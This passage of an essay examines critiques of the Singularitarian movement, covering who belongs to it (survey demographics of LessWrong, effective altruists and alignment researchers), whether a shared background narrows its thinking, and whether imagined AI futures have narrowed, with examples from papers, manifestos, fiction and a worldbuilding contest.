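Barkett acknowledges that two essays are a small sample. He didn't study readers, so he can describe what the essays attempt but can't tell whether they persuade anybody. Neither author is a self-declared Singularitarian, and Amodei tries to avoid what he calls "sci-fi baggage". Amodei also explains that he had previously focused on the risks of AI in public and held back from discussing the benefits. A study of the one essay he wrote about the benefits was therefore likely to find that the risks played a minor role.

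### In defence of translation

Engineers can reply that nobody can test an objection without translating it. Weyl gives a good example, though he uses it for another purpose. In the mid-twentieth century, government economists relied on past figures suggesting that a country could lower unemployment by accepting some inflation. Critics such as Robert Lucas objected that businesses, unlike parts of a machine, would notice the policy and adjust to it.

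Economists put this into their equations. Suppose a government accepts 2 per cent inflation in order to lower unemployment. If nobody reacts, prices rise by 2 per cent every year. If businesses expect last year's inflation to continue and add it to their own increases, inflation is 2 per cent in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the tenth. This example is much simpler than anything Lucas proposed, but it shows why it helps to translate an objection into equations. Planners could have politely acknowledged the complaint that they treat people like machinery and changed nothing. Economists turned it into a forecast, and the high inflation of the 1970s gave them a reason to take it seriously.

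Weyl would answer that the economists changed their models but kept running things from the same aggregate statistics, with the same people in charge. That objection is fair, but it is separate from Lucas's.

Another defence is that critics often attack the advocates instead of the argument. David Wood, a futurist who wants the public to take the singularity seriously, calls the advocates' mistakes the "Singularity Shadow". Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow* lists seven. Advocates name exact dates, assume that the outcome is fixed, hype particular methods and companies, play down the dangers, use "singularity" for several ideas at once, oppose all regulation, and neglect nearer problems such as climate change. Wood compares people who insist on a year like 2045 to the Bible scholars who expected the rapture in 1843. None of these mistakes refutes his core argument, which is only that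 entities much more intelligent and powerful than humans may emerge and that people can influence how this goes.

Wood is right about the logic, and he accepts that his critics' points have real consequences. He defends regulation at length, citing leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and he says that work on climate change can't wait for a superintelligence to take over. But if every failed prediction is assigned to the shadow, none can count against the core. His list also omits narrowness, so an advocate could correct all seven mistakes without ever asking what the ten people meant about the river. Wood comes closest to Yuk Hui or Noelani Arista when he doubts that a machine and all of humanity would agree on a single set of "super ethics", but he raises that doubt to warn people about machines.

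### Belief as a symptom

In his next chapter, Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood explains why critics remain unconvinced. He draws on Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, which holds that people build much of their culture to dull their fear of dying. Wood suspects that some critics fear humanity's extinction or demotion, and that others still half hope for an immortal soul, so they seize on any argument that AI is overrated. He says their arguments deserve examination too, but if a critic denies being afraid, Wood can treat that as further denial.

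Critics of the movement do this at least as often. Lanier told Yudkowsky that he sounded like a fundamentalist. The phrase "campus imperialism" and Dale Carrico's account of "The Future" as a product of present wishes and fears both explain a belief by what it does for the believer. On the other side, the forum post *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* attributes Weyl's criticism of the rationalists to projection.

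Barkett comes close to a theory that no essay could contradict. He treats Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic as a way of making the company seem indispensable, but a critic would presumably have drawn the same conclusion if Amodei had praised Anthropic on every page. Silence and praise can't both be evidence for that conclusion, and a reader who counts both as evidence learns nothing from the essay. Suppose a reader thinks an essay is equally likely to be a bid for authority or not, and that 60 per cent of such bids mention the author's company often, compared with 30 per cent of other essays. Frequent mentions should raise the reader's estimate that the essay is a bid for authority from 50 to 67 per cent, and few or no mentions should lower it to 36 per cent.

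Agre understood why engineers react badly to this kind of explanation. Social scientists assume that people can keep a system going through habits of speech they never chose, so they can describe those habits without blaming anyone. Most engineers have never encountered this idea, so they hear an accusation of bad faith and respond angrily, and the critic notes down the anger. Agre himself had pressed Heidegger on unwilling colleagues and is sure he caused a lot of bad will. Looking back, he calls invoking philosophy as an outside authority tempting but destructive, and says the hardest part was to keep talking constructively with researchers he considered wildly mistaken.

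### A test for absorption

A better test would look at what happens to the objection, not at who raised it. A reply answers an objection rather than merely absorbing it if the objection could still change a forecast, a decision or who decides.

Ray Kurzweil's reply about technologies that level off passes the test, because he would have to change his forecast if no successor appeared. He also promises subtler machines to people who fear losing something human. That reply fails, because their fear couldn't change anything he forecasts or recommends. Lucas's objection, by contrast, changed a forecast and a policy. Alexander's defence of rules also passes, because he says that trials can show where judgement does better. He cites research on the diagnosis of psychosis in which doctors who combined a formula with their own judgement usually did worse than the formula alone. If the doctors had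 usually done better, he would have had a reason to recommend them.

To pass the test, an objection must be able to change the thing it was aimed at. In the dam example, if 41 of the ninety turned against the dam, the ten would win by 51 votes to 49, so their view could change the decision even if it were treated as a preference. But they had objected to settling the matter by vote, and no result of the vote can address that. Similarly, Weyl's comparison with the dictator was aimed at who decides, so a safer dictator would not answer it.

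The word "could" also shows little, because nearly everybody claims to be open to persuasion. The claim means more if people say beforehand which result would change their minds, and by when. Barkett might state what an essay by the head of an AI company would have to contain to count as a genuine concession, and then check the next ten such essays against that standard. Wood might say which failed prediction would count against the core. Weyl could describe a case in which votes and surveys would give the experts all the information they need.

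Passing the test doesn't oblige anyone to accept the objection. The ninety can consider the claim that the river is kin, reject it for reasons they are willing to state, and build the dam. An objection that fails the test may still have value, because some objections take years to reach the point where they could change anything. Agre spent a long time writing about cutlery and reading Heidegger before either led to a program that anyone could run, and a colleague who applied the test in his first year would have told him to work on his thesis instead.

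## Who makes up the movement, and does it shape what it thinks?

If everyone in a movement had Philip Agre's narrow technical education, they might all misread the same things, with nobody nearby to correct them. Critics say that engineers dominate the Singularitarian movement. Nobody seems to have surveyed Singularitarians specifically, but there are figures for three neighbouring groups: readers of LessWrong, effective altruists, and researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

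### The nearest groups anyone has counted

Of the three, LessWrong has the closest historical ties to the movement, since Yudkowsky's essays drew its first readers. Its unofficial survey for 2024 had 279 respondents, of whom 267 gave a profession. About 58 per cent worked in or studied computing, including 15 per cent in AI. Only eleven people (4 per cent) chose engineering, so engineers dominate only if programmers count as engineers, but Lanier and Ito clearly have programmers in mind. Adding the mathematicians and physicists brings the technical share to 69 per cent. Five people chose art and four chose philosophy.

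Ninety-two per cent of respondents were male at birth, 78 per cent were non-Hispanic white, and almost half lived in the United States. Three lived in India, and no country in Africa, Latin America or East Asia had enough respondents to be listed separately in the results.

These figures describe people who chose to answer. The survey attracted 3,083 people in 2016 but only 186 in 2022, so most readers may now ignore it. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 172 of the 186 replies arrived in the first week, which suggests that the survey mainly reaches regular visitors.

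Effective altruists are a larger and more mixed group. Their 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 69 per cent were men and 26 per cent were women. Three quarters of those who gave their ethnicity were white. They were more alike in politics, with 70 per cent on the left and under 5 per cent on the right. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, more than one in seven respondents came from Oxford, Cambridge or an Ivy League university. But these surveys are a poor guide to Singularitarians, because many people join effective altruism to pay for malaria nets or improve the lives of farm animals, and some of them think the singularity is a distraction.

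Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruiting nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong. Most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservatives. Berg and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the sample were male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Both figures can be right only if about 7 per cent were neither men nor women or did not answer.

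Alignment researchers share the Singularitarian interest in making powerful machines safe, but recruiting them through LessWrong would tend to exaggerate how much they resemble its readers. The three groups also overlap, so their similar figures are not independent evidence. None of the surveys was designed to reach Kurzweil's readers, the executives who attend Singularity University, or the heads of AI companies. The heads of AI companies probably have more influence over what gets built than all the respondents combined.

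Newer figures come from *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* by MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. Among applicants who stated their gender, women made up 24 per cent of the earliest group and 31 per cent of the summer 2026 group. In the 2026 group, 8.3 per cent of the men and 7.0 per cent of the women met the mentors' standard, a difference that could be due to chance. So applicants are becoming more varied, at least by gender, and the selection process doesn't obviously reverse this.

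The selection does favour technical training. For fellowships in experimental work, MATS bases 50 per cent of an applicant's score on research skills, 35 per cent on technical ability (machine learning, software engineering and mathematics) and 15 per cent on soft skills. It multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the project. An anthropologist with perfect research and soft skills but no technical ability would therefore get 0.45 out of 1 (0.30 + 0 + 0.15). Someone with directly relevant experience who scored 0.6 on everything would get 0.60. This is a sensible way to hire people who must write code, and MATS (2026) also offers tracks in policy, governance and theory. But a field that fills many of its places this way will keep a technical majority even if nobody involved dislikes the humanities.

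### What Singularity University left out

Singularity University should be easier to judge, because it published what it taught. In *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan complains that the university "offers no courses in the humanities and culture", and lists literature, history, art, classics, music and philosophy among the missing subjects.

Heffernan's claim is nearly right, but it is too strong about philosophy. The original track that combined ethics with policy and law could have included some. Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, an archived page from the institution's early years, lists Marc Goodman, a former police officer known for his work on cybercrime, as the track's chair, so any philosophy in it was probably not very deep. Kurzweil and the forecaster Paul Saffo chaired futures studies. More recently, Singularity University has listed Alix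 Rübsaam, a philosopher of technology, as an expert on AI and ethics.

The students' backgrounds were more varied than the subjects they were taught. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class. The Taipei Times (2009) interviewed one member, Sofya Yampolsky, who had a background in the arts and futures studies. Another, Marianne Ryan, was finishing a degree in information science and said that the mixture of experts made huge problems easier to approach. Ryan may well have been right, but nine weeks of robotics and nanotechnology teach arts students about engineering without necessarily teaching engineers about the arts.

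Although a short course on technology doesn't have to teach the classics, their omission matters at Singularity University because the university promised to address "humanity's grand challenges", among which Heffernan lists war, colonialism and social inequality. As an example of what a literature course could add, she notes that the word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which she reads as being about factories that turned people into machines. An engineer who reads such stories as early product descriptions will ask how soon somebody can build the robot and miss the criticism of factories.

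### Does technical training change people?

A list of courses doesn't show what students come to believe. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist whose father had founded Stanford's computer science department, did fieldwork among AI researchers from 1986 into the 1990s. She attended their meetings, interviewed them and watched them build expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement.

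The researchers usually interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. They spoke of knowledge as something they could extract from the expert's head. Forsythe had learned as an anthropologist that people often can't describe what they do, and that much of what they know depends on colleagues and surroundings. A nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before she can give a reason. If the researchers only ask her for reasons, they miss this part of her skill and can't tell that they have missed it.

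Forsythe found the same omission in how the researchers described themselves. When she asked about their work, they talked about building systems and left out the meetings, messages and conversations that took up much of the day. She could compare what they said with what she saw them do, so this is good evidence that they shared a habit. It is weaker evidence of where the habit came from. She didn't follow them from school, and they may have chosen computing because they already thought this way.

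She also showed that adding a different kind of expert may not be enough. She later took part in a project to write a program that explained migraine to patients. Ethnographers on the team recorded what patients wanted to know, but they didn't have enough say in the design, and the prototype largely passed on the doctors' view of the illness.

The sociologist Erin Cech came closer to separating training from selection. In a 2014 study, she used repeated surveys of more than 300 engineering students who had entered four American colleges in 2003: MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin and Smith. The students rated the importance of their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. Since the surveys followed the same people, Cech could see whether their ratings changed.

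Engineering students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their degrees. Cech blamed a "culture of disengagement", in which students learn to treat social questions as separate from real engineering. Students cared more about public welfare where they thought their programme emphasised it, which suggests that teachers could limit the decline.

The study had no similar group of history or nursing students for comparison, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to engineering. Idealism may fade in most people between 18 and 22. The sample was also narrow, with students from only four colleges in the north-eastern United States, and they answered before most of today's AI researchers had started university.

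Applying Cech's result to Singularitarians is also risky, because they worry about the welfare of the whole species, sometimes to the exclusion of everything else. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers rated themselves high on compassion as a moral value. They may be the engineers who kept their concern for others' welfare throughout their education. Cech's work is more useful for explaining a division of labour in which engineers build the machine and assume that its social effects are for someone else to study.

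Some people in the movement don't fit the engineering stereotype, such as the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Since the 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Natasha Vita-More, a specialist in human enhancement, has published in journals of art and new media, according to the editors' biographies in More and Vita-More. Yudkowsky never went to university, so an engineering degree can't have narrowed his thinking.

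These people did more to shape the movement's ideas than the programmers who filled in the surveys. But most of the philosophers and economists on this list share the programmers' liking for probabilities, thought experiments and explicit models. A philosopher who calculates the expected value of the far future may have more in common with a software engineer than with a colleague who teaches Heidegger. Academic training is also a poor guide to who will become a critic, since Lanier, Ito, Agre and Timnit Gebru are all technologists.

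### When agreement becomes a qualification

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent about five years around effective altruism, argued to the movement in 2020 that shared opinions may do more harm than shared degrees. Effective altruists look for "value-aligned" colleagues because it is quicker to work with people who already agree, but Cremer couldn't find a clear definition of the term.

She thought three features of the community strengthened this preference over time. Its members were alike to begin with. A few central organisations controlled much of the money and many of the desirable jobs. And members admired intelligence so much that they deferred to leaders reputed to be very intelligent.

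Suppose a newcomer thinks a leader has made a basic mistake. She may be right, or she may have misunderstood, so she risks looking slow if she speaks. She can safely correct a detail, and members can take such corrections as proof that the community welcomes criticism. If she doubts the whole approach, she may keep quiet or leave. The people who remain agree a little more than before, and the next leaders and grant recipients come from among them. The community gradually loses the people who would have noticed its mistakes, without anyone intending to silence them.

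Cremer's best statistic came from a 2019 survey in which 81 per cent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only results determine whether an action is right. Among professional philosophers, 23 per cent leaned that way. She admitted that little of her evidence was this systematic and that much of it came from her own experience.

Effective altruists who replied to her had a good explanation for the statistic, which is that a movement devoted to getting better results will attract people who think results are what matter. One of them also argued that almost every moral theory says preventing human extinction is good, so the movement resembles an interest group for the future and doesn't have to represent all humanity. This argument works well for stopping an epidemic, but less well for a Singularitarian who wants to decide what a superintelligence should do once extinction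 has been prevented, because moral theories disagree about that.

Others defended deference and hierarchy, arguing that members can't investigate everything themselves, that central organisations help them coordinate, and that every field has its revered pioneers. Cremer accepted that such habits are normal, but thought them unsuitable for a group that hadn't yet settled what it was aiming for. Several respondents agreed with much of her post, which is some evidence that members were still open to criticism, though people who had already left were unlikely to reply.

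FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Cremer's account would help explain why effective altruists trusted him, but professional investors with no interest in the movement's values trusted him too, which makes his case weaker evidence for her account.

A survey by Berg and colleagues complicates her account of intelligence. They asked alignment researchers which single quality makes a person most effective, then asked what the community would say. Respondents overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence by a factor of about two and a half. Most also thought in 2024 that human-level AI was more than five years away, but believed their colleagues expected it sooner. If this is typical, people may be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist. In one way this is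 worse than ordinary agreement, because each person privately has a doubt that would reassure the others, but it is also easier to fix, since a survey can reveal it.

In a related argument, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said that people who all start with the same few books are likely to make "correlated mistakes". Newcomers to AI safety often had to absorb Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's essays before anyone would discuss the subject seriously with them. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw in an argument. If they are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If they all learned to think from the same books and overlook the same flaws, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

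Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that classic arguments about AI risk often treated two different jumps as one: the jump to human-level AI and the jump from there to superintelligence. Readers who accepted both at once had not asked whether evidence for the first was also evidence for the second.

One researcher replied that he had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. He brought habits from numerical computing, where programmers expect every calculation to contain some error. He thought most of the classic arguments needed some repair to allow for such errors, but that the repairs were not hard. As an outsider, he found something to correct but kept most of the conclusion. Another respondent noted that many leading researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, knew Bostrom's and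 Yudkowsky's work but accepted only parts of it.

The shared reading list is probably less influential now than it was then. In one online tracker of AI safety papers, five of the nine papers listed for 2019 involved a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 listed for 2026. Most of the growth has come from researchers elsewhere, who may also have a common education, but in machine learning.

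### The theorem about varied groups

People who want a more varied movement often cite a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who said they had proved that a group of varied problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. The theorem seems to support the critics' case, so its assumptions need checking.

Hong and Page model a problem as a range of possible solutions, each with a score, and only one at the top. A solver starts at one solution and moves to better ones until she gets stuck. They assume that no solver makes things worse, that none can reach the top from every starting point, and that wherever the group gets stuck below the top, at least one kind of solver can find a better solution. They also assume that a single kind of solver performs best on average.

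They then fill a pool with many copies of each kind of solver. The best individuals in the pool are all copies of the best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so whenever one gets stuck, another can continue, and the group always reaches the top.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which the best solvers weren't all copies of one another. It had 2,000 positions around a ring, each with a random score between 0 and 100. Each solver used an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12, such as 3, 8 and 11. It checked the positions that many places ahead and moved whenever it found a higher score. There were 1,320 possible lists (12 × 11 × 10). Teams of the ten best solvers reached an average score of about 92.6, while random teams of ten reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have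 similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both results. She found an error in the theorem as stated and argued that the corrected version was trivial, since a group that can always improve its answer will beat many copies of someone who can't. She also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer later defended the simulation by showing that a team's diversity helped explain its success even apart from random selection. He and other researchers, including Patrick Grim, also found that the result depends on the problem. When neighbouring positions have similar scores, so that skill in one place is useful in another, a team of the best solvers can outperform a diverse one.

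Thompson was right that the theorem is weak support for arguments about real institutions. Its conclusion is close to its assumptions, and nobody knows whether designing a safe AI is more like Hong and Page's random ring or the smoother one. The simulation still illustrates how a team of excellent people can fail because their skills are too similar.

A limit of both models that matters more here is that every solver uses the same scores. The solvers look for better solutions in different places, but they always agree on which solution is better. In the dispute over the river, they would all agree about the dam and differ only in how to design it. The theorem therefore doesn't support Yuk Hui and Noelani Arista's call to include people with other purposes.

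Studies of real people offer modest support for mixing backgrounds. In the early 2000s, the psychologist Samuel Sommers assembled 29 six-person mock juries, some all white and some with two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for longer and discussed more of the facts. Their white members also made fewer factual errors than jurors on all-white juries, so the benefit didn't come only from what the Black jurors said. But the case involved a Black defendant, and race may matter less to a group checking a proof. In 2012, Hans van Dijk and colleagues combined 146 studies of working teams. On average, teams with more varied expertise and education performed slightly better, while variety in age, sex and ethnicity was almost unrelated to performance.

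Background and opinion therefore need to be measured separately. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, women were more likely than men to want alignment to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a technical degree or to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence. That suggests that recruiting more women would bring in some different opinions. But the sample can't have included more than about twenty women, and more than 55 per cent of all respondents already wanted a more multidisciplinary field. A movement could recruit people from fifty countries and still require them all to agree with Bostrom before they start. A group of white male programmers from California might disagree widely but, as Arista might point out, still lack knowledge held in other cultures, such as knowledge of taro.

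## Has the range of imagined futures narrowed?

A group of similar people doesn't necessarily limit what everyone else imagines. Critics who say that Singularitarians have left everyone else with fewer futures to choose from need evidence of what other people imagined on at least two dates.

### How to measure a narrowing

A researcher could collect scenarios published in two years, sort them by type, and compare how evenly each year's scenarios are spread across the types. One measure of evenness is entropy, which information theorists use to measure how hard it is to guess the type of a randomly chosen item. To calculate each year's entropy, she multiplies each type's share of that year's total, *p*, by log₂(1/*p*), then adds the results.

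If twenty hypothetical scenarios are split evenly among four types, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which type a random scenario belongs to. If 17 scenarios belong to one type and the other types have one each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits, equivalent to roughly 1.8 equally common types.

The result depends on who chooses the types. Suppose a critic sorts the twenty scenarios by what machines become. She counts 17 in which they become our superiors, and one each in which they become our tools, our relatives, or something people decide to do without. A Singularitarian sorts the same twenty by how they end, and counts six extinctions, six paradises, five mergers of people with machines and three other endings. The entropy of his sorting is about 1.95 bits, almost the maximum for four types. She would object that he has counted different endings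 of the same story as different types, and he would reply that paradise and extinction are very different futures. A fair study would need people from several backgrounds to sort the scenarios and report whether the result held when the types changed.

Entropy also depends only on each type's share of the scenarios, so it can fall even as unusual scenarios become more numerous. If one scenario of each of four types appeared in 1990, and a hundred appeared in 2025, with 85 of one type and five of each of the others, entropy would fall from 2 bits to 0.85. Yet there would be five times as many scenarios of every unusual type. A fall can also reflect better knowledge, as when forecasts of a hurricane's path converge as the storm approaches land. Convergence is more suspicious when people are describing what they want.

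Finally, instead of scenarios, the researcher could count readers or the money spent on bringing about each future. If the twenty scenarios are split evenly between types, but 97 per cent of readers see scenarios of one type and 1 per cent see each of the others, the entropy by readers is only 0.24 bits. So critics may be claiming that people imagine fewer futures, that funders pay for fewer, or that the public hears of fewer, and any of these could be true without the others.

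### What AI research is for

Nobody seems to have done the full study, but a partial one exists for AI research. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane describes how she and her colleagues read 100 of the most cited machine-learning papers and noted which values their authors appealed to. Performance came up in 87 per cent of the papers, efficiency in 73 per cent and novelty in 63 per cent. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Seventy-one per cent did not mention any social need or impact, and only 3 per cent contained a rigorous attempt to connect the research with a need.

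Researchers may have a purpose they don't mention, just as an engineer can write about stronger concrete without mentioning housing. Birhane's team also chose highly cited papers, so they learned more about the work other researchers notice than about research papers in general.

They compare the authors' ties in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled, to 79 per cent, and the share with ties to the largest technology companies rose more than fivefold, to 58 per cent. The share with ties to universities fell to 81 per cent. Because the company and university shares add up to 160 per cent, at least 60 per cent of the later papers had ties to both, so companies had mostly joined academics rather than replaced them.

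Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025), in *AI for Just Work*, use these results to argue that AI research has become a "monoculture" of aims, chiefly replacing people and raising productivity. They accept that researchers hold other visions, but say these remain in niches such as "AI for social good". They collected no new data, relying instead on Birhane's work and a survey that mostly asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks and jobs. Those answers are weak evidence of what researchers want, because people can predict an outcome without wanting it.

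Jin and colleagues are more persuasive when they show that a different aim leads to different technical work. They assume that a model always leaves out part of what it models, that nobody's work deserves contempt, and that such values come before growth and efficiency. They apply these assumptions to programs that generate artificial medical images. A researcher who wants better performance will ask how realistic the images look. Jin and colleagues also ask whether a doctor could mistake one for a picture of a real patient, so they want a clear label on every image, tests in real clinics and a right for the people affected to refuse the technology. These are modest changes, and they say they have tried the approach only in this project.

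*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* attributes some of the narrowness to exclusion. Communities that will have to live with AI have little say in its goals, experts from other disciplines often answer narrow questions without shaping the research, and few people outside large companies can afford the computing power. The paper cites a reported agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a goal to which a historian or a nurse would have little to contribute.

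The position paper also points out that for decades, researchers neglected the deep-learning methods that now dominate AI, while the industry invested in expert systems. This history is a good reason to fund several approaches, but it also shows that a field can recover from a narrow period. Defenders of AGI say that better definitions would solve the problem. The paper replies that people like AGI as a goal because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. The paper doesn't measure whether talk of AGI has made exclusion worse.

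Some evidence points the other way. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers receive significantly more citations than academic ones but don't neglect the social aspects of technology. It also found that authors disclose too few conflicts of interest, and it suggests that commercial ties mainly affect which questions researchers choose. That influence would be hard to detect in any single paper.

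### Three manifestos

Arguments about the dangers of AI might narrow people's choices too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, for people who fear extinction; Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible; and DAIR's research philosophy, for scholars who study AI's present harms. The paper examines what future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, what part science plays and how much choice people have.

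They conclude that all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch", Andreessen's is the free market, and DAIR's is control by the communities affected, including the right not to build something. On this reading, the movement's critics also narrow the options.

The parallel is somewhat overstated. A warning that disaster will follow unless people stop still leaves them a choice, though it can fairly be criticized for ignoring other ways to avoid the disaster. Unlike MIRI's remedy, DAIR's also lets different communities make different choices. Three manifestos that disagree about almost everything are weak evidence of a narrow debate, and one text per camp can't show what most of its members think.

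Two earlier studies that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite are more informative about the views governments hear. Bakiner read 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found conflicting views of what AI is and how far law can guide it. Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries described AI as inevitable and disruptive, although their plans for it differed. So governments seem to hear a variety of views about how to manage AI, while officially presenting its arrival as inevitable.

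Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers, just as Barkett couldn't say whom his two executives' essays had persuaded.

### Robots in stories and pictures

Most people meet intelligent machines in stories before they read any policy. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

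| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: nobody needs you |
| Gratification: machines fulfil your desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on you |

Control connects the two columns, because robots free their owners from work but may leave other people without jobs.

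Cave and Dihal set out to find a few themes that many stories share, so their use of only eight headings for 300 works doesn't show that the works are alike. They also don't compare one decade with another here. *Scary Robots*, a study of public opinion that uses the same headings, describes them as a scheme for stories from the English-speaking West. None of the eight quite fits the AI that Keith Goulet was willing, with a proviso, to call a younger brother or sister.

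In a later paper, *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that people usually picture intelligent machines as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They looked at humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images, and films and television. They searched Google for images through an anonymous browser so that their browsing history wouldn't affect the results. The top results for "artificial intelligence" included two images of human hands and two of humanoid robots, all of them white.

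"The Whiteness of AI" offers three explanations for why intelligent machines are usually portrayed as white. Mostly white designers may reproduce what seems normal to them. Western culture has long associated intelligence and authority with white people, so an intelligent, authoritative machine is made to look white too. And in stories where white robots do the menial work, a white owner can live a life of ease without meeting anyone of another race. The last explanation is the most relevant to whether imagined futures have narrowed, because it concerns who is present in them.

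Cave and Dihal call their methods qualitative, and four pictures are a small sample. The white plastic might also partly reflect a fashion for white appliances, such as fridges. Cave and Dihal do cite an experiment in which 53 to 70 per cent of participants assigned a robot the race its colouring suggested, and at most 20 per cent said race did not apply. But the experimenters had matched the robots' colours to skin tones in photographs, so the result doesn't show that people see robots made of ordinary white plastic as racially white.

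Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, replied that films and products present whiteness in many ways and that gender also matters. Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White people and white-looking machines get a broad range of parts, from servant to genius, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. As in the problem of the two sorters, somebody who classifies films by the robot's role will find much more variety than somebody who classifies them by who gets each role.

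In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most stories about AI are "written for and by young, white men" and that this directly influences AI researchers. Her colleague Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that cites Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he devised to make his plots work. The report shows that ideas from fiction can end up in military documents, but not that researchers would have built different machines if they had read different novels.

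### A contest with rules

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation close to the Singularitarians that campaigns on the extreme risks of AI, has paid people to imagine more futures. In 2022 it offered $100,000 in prizes for detailed accounts of a hopeful world in 2045. Entrants wrote a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045, stories about a day in the life of the world's inhabitants, answers to a list of questions and a creative piece.

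They also had to follow the ground rules of the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding Competition*. AGI had to have existed for at least five years by 2045. The United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America were quickly becoming major players. There had been no major war or global catastrophe, and the world could not be a dystopia.

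The judges chose twenty finalists from about 150 entries. Jackson Wagner, a contestant who recommended his favourites among them, contrasted the wild science fiction of some with the sensible, professional tone of a scenario by seven people who had studied AI governance and existential risk. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), second prize went to researchers from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Cave and Dihal wrote *The Whiteness of AI*. Critics of the movement and people close to it can evidently work on the same future when invited.

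The contest is good evidence of variety in how people might govern themselves and spend their days once AGI exists. It can't show variety in views about whether AGI should exist, because the rules required every entry to include AGI by 2040. Even an entrant who shared the institute's concerns said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the contest that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as it did in their own story and for people to handle it well. The entries therefore show what people can imagine within the contest's rules, which is not always what they expect.

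Novelists don't have to follow such rules, and they have treated the singularity with much less respect. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy, so ordinary people can still have adventures elsewhere. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through a singularity in which automated companies leave humans behind. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) has no intelligence explosion. A former zookeeper spends years raising a digital creature and worrying about software updates after the company that made it has gone out of business. Noelani Arista and Archer Pechawis might recognise some of their own ideas in that relationship.

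A Jewish artist published a stranger alternative in 2024. He compares Kurzweil's six epochs with the teaching of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim taught that the last age was still to come and that people would then live by pure spiritual knowledge. In the artist's reading, Kurzweil replaces the Spirit with superintelligence but keeps the same story, including a single salvation for everyone.

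The artist then returns to the start of the Hebrew Bible. The word for God in the creation story, *Elohim*, is plural in form, and he reads it as several gods who create the world together, each bound to its own people, plants and land. From this he imagines many local AIs, each answerable to a particular people, instead of one for humanity. Most readers will doubt the translation, because *Elohim* usually takes a singular verb in that story, and he calls his version speculative and possibly heretical. He also warns that the idea of a god for each people and its land can slide towards fascism. Even if his translation is wrong, he has imagined a different future, as Yuk Hui did with cosmotechnics and as Veitas and Weinbaum did with their many species of mind.

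### Excited and nervous

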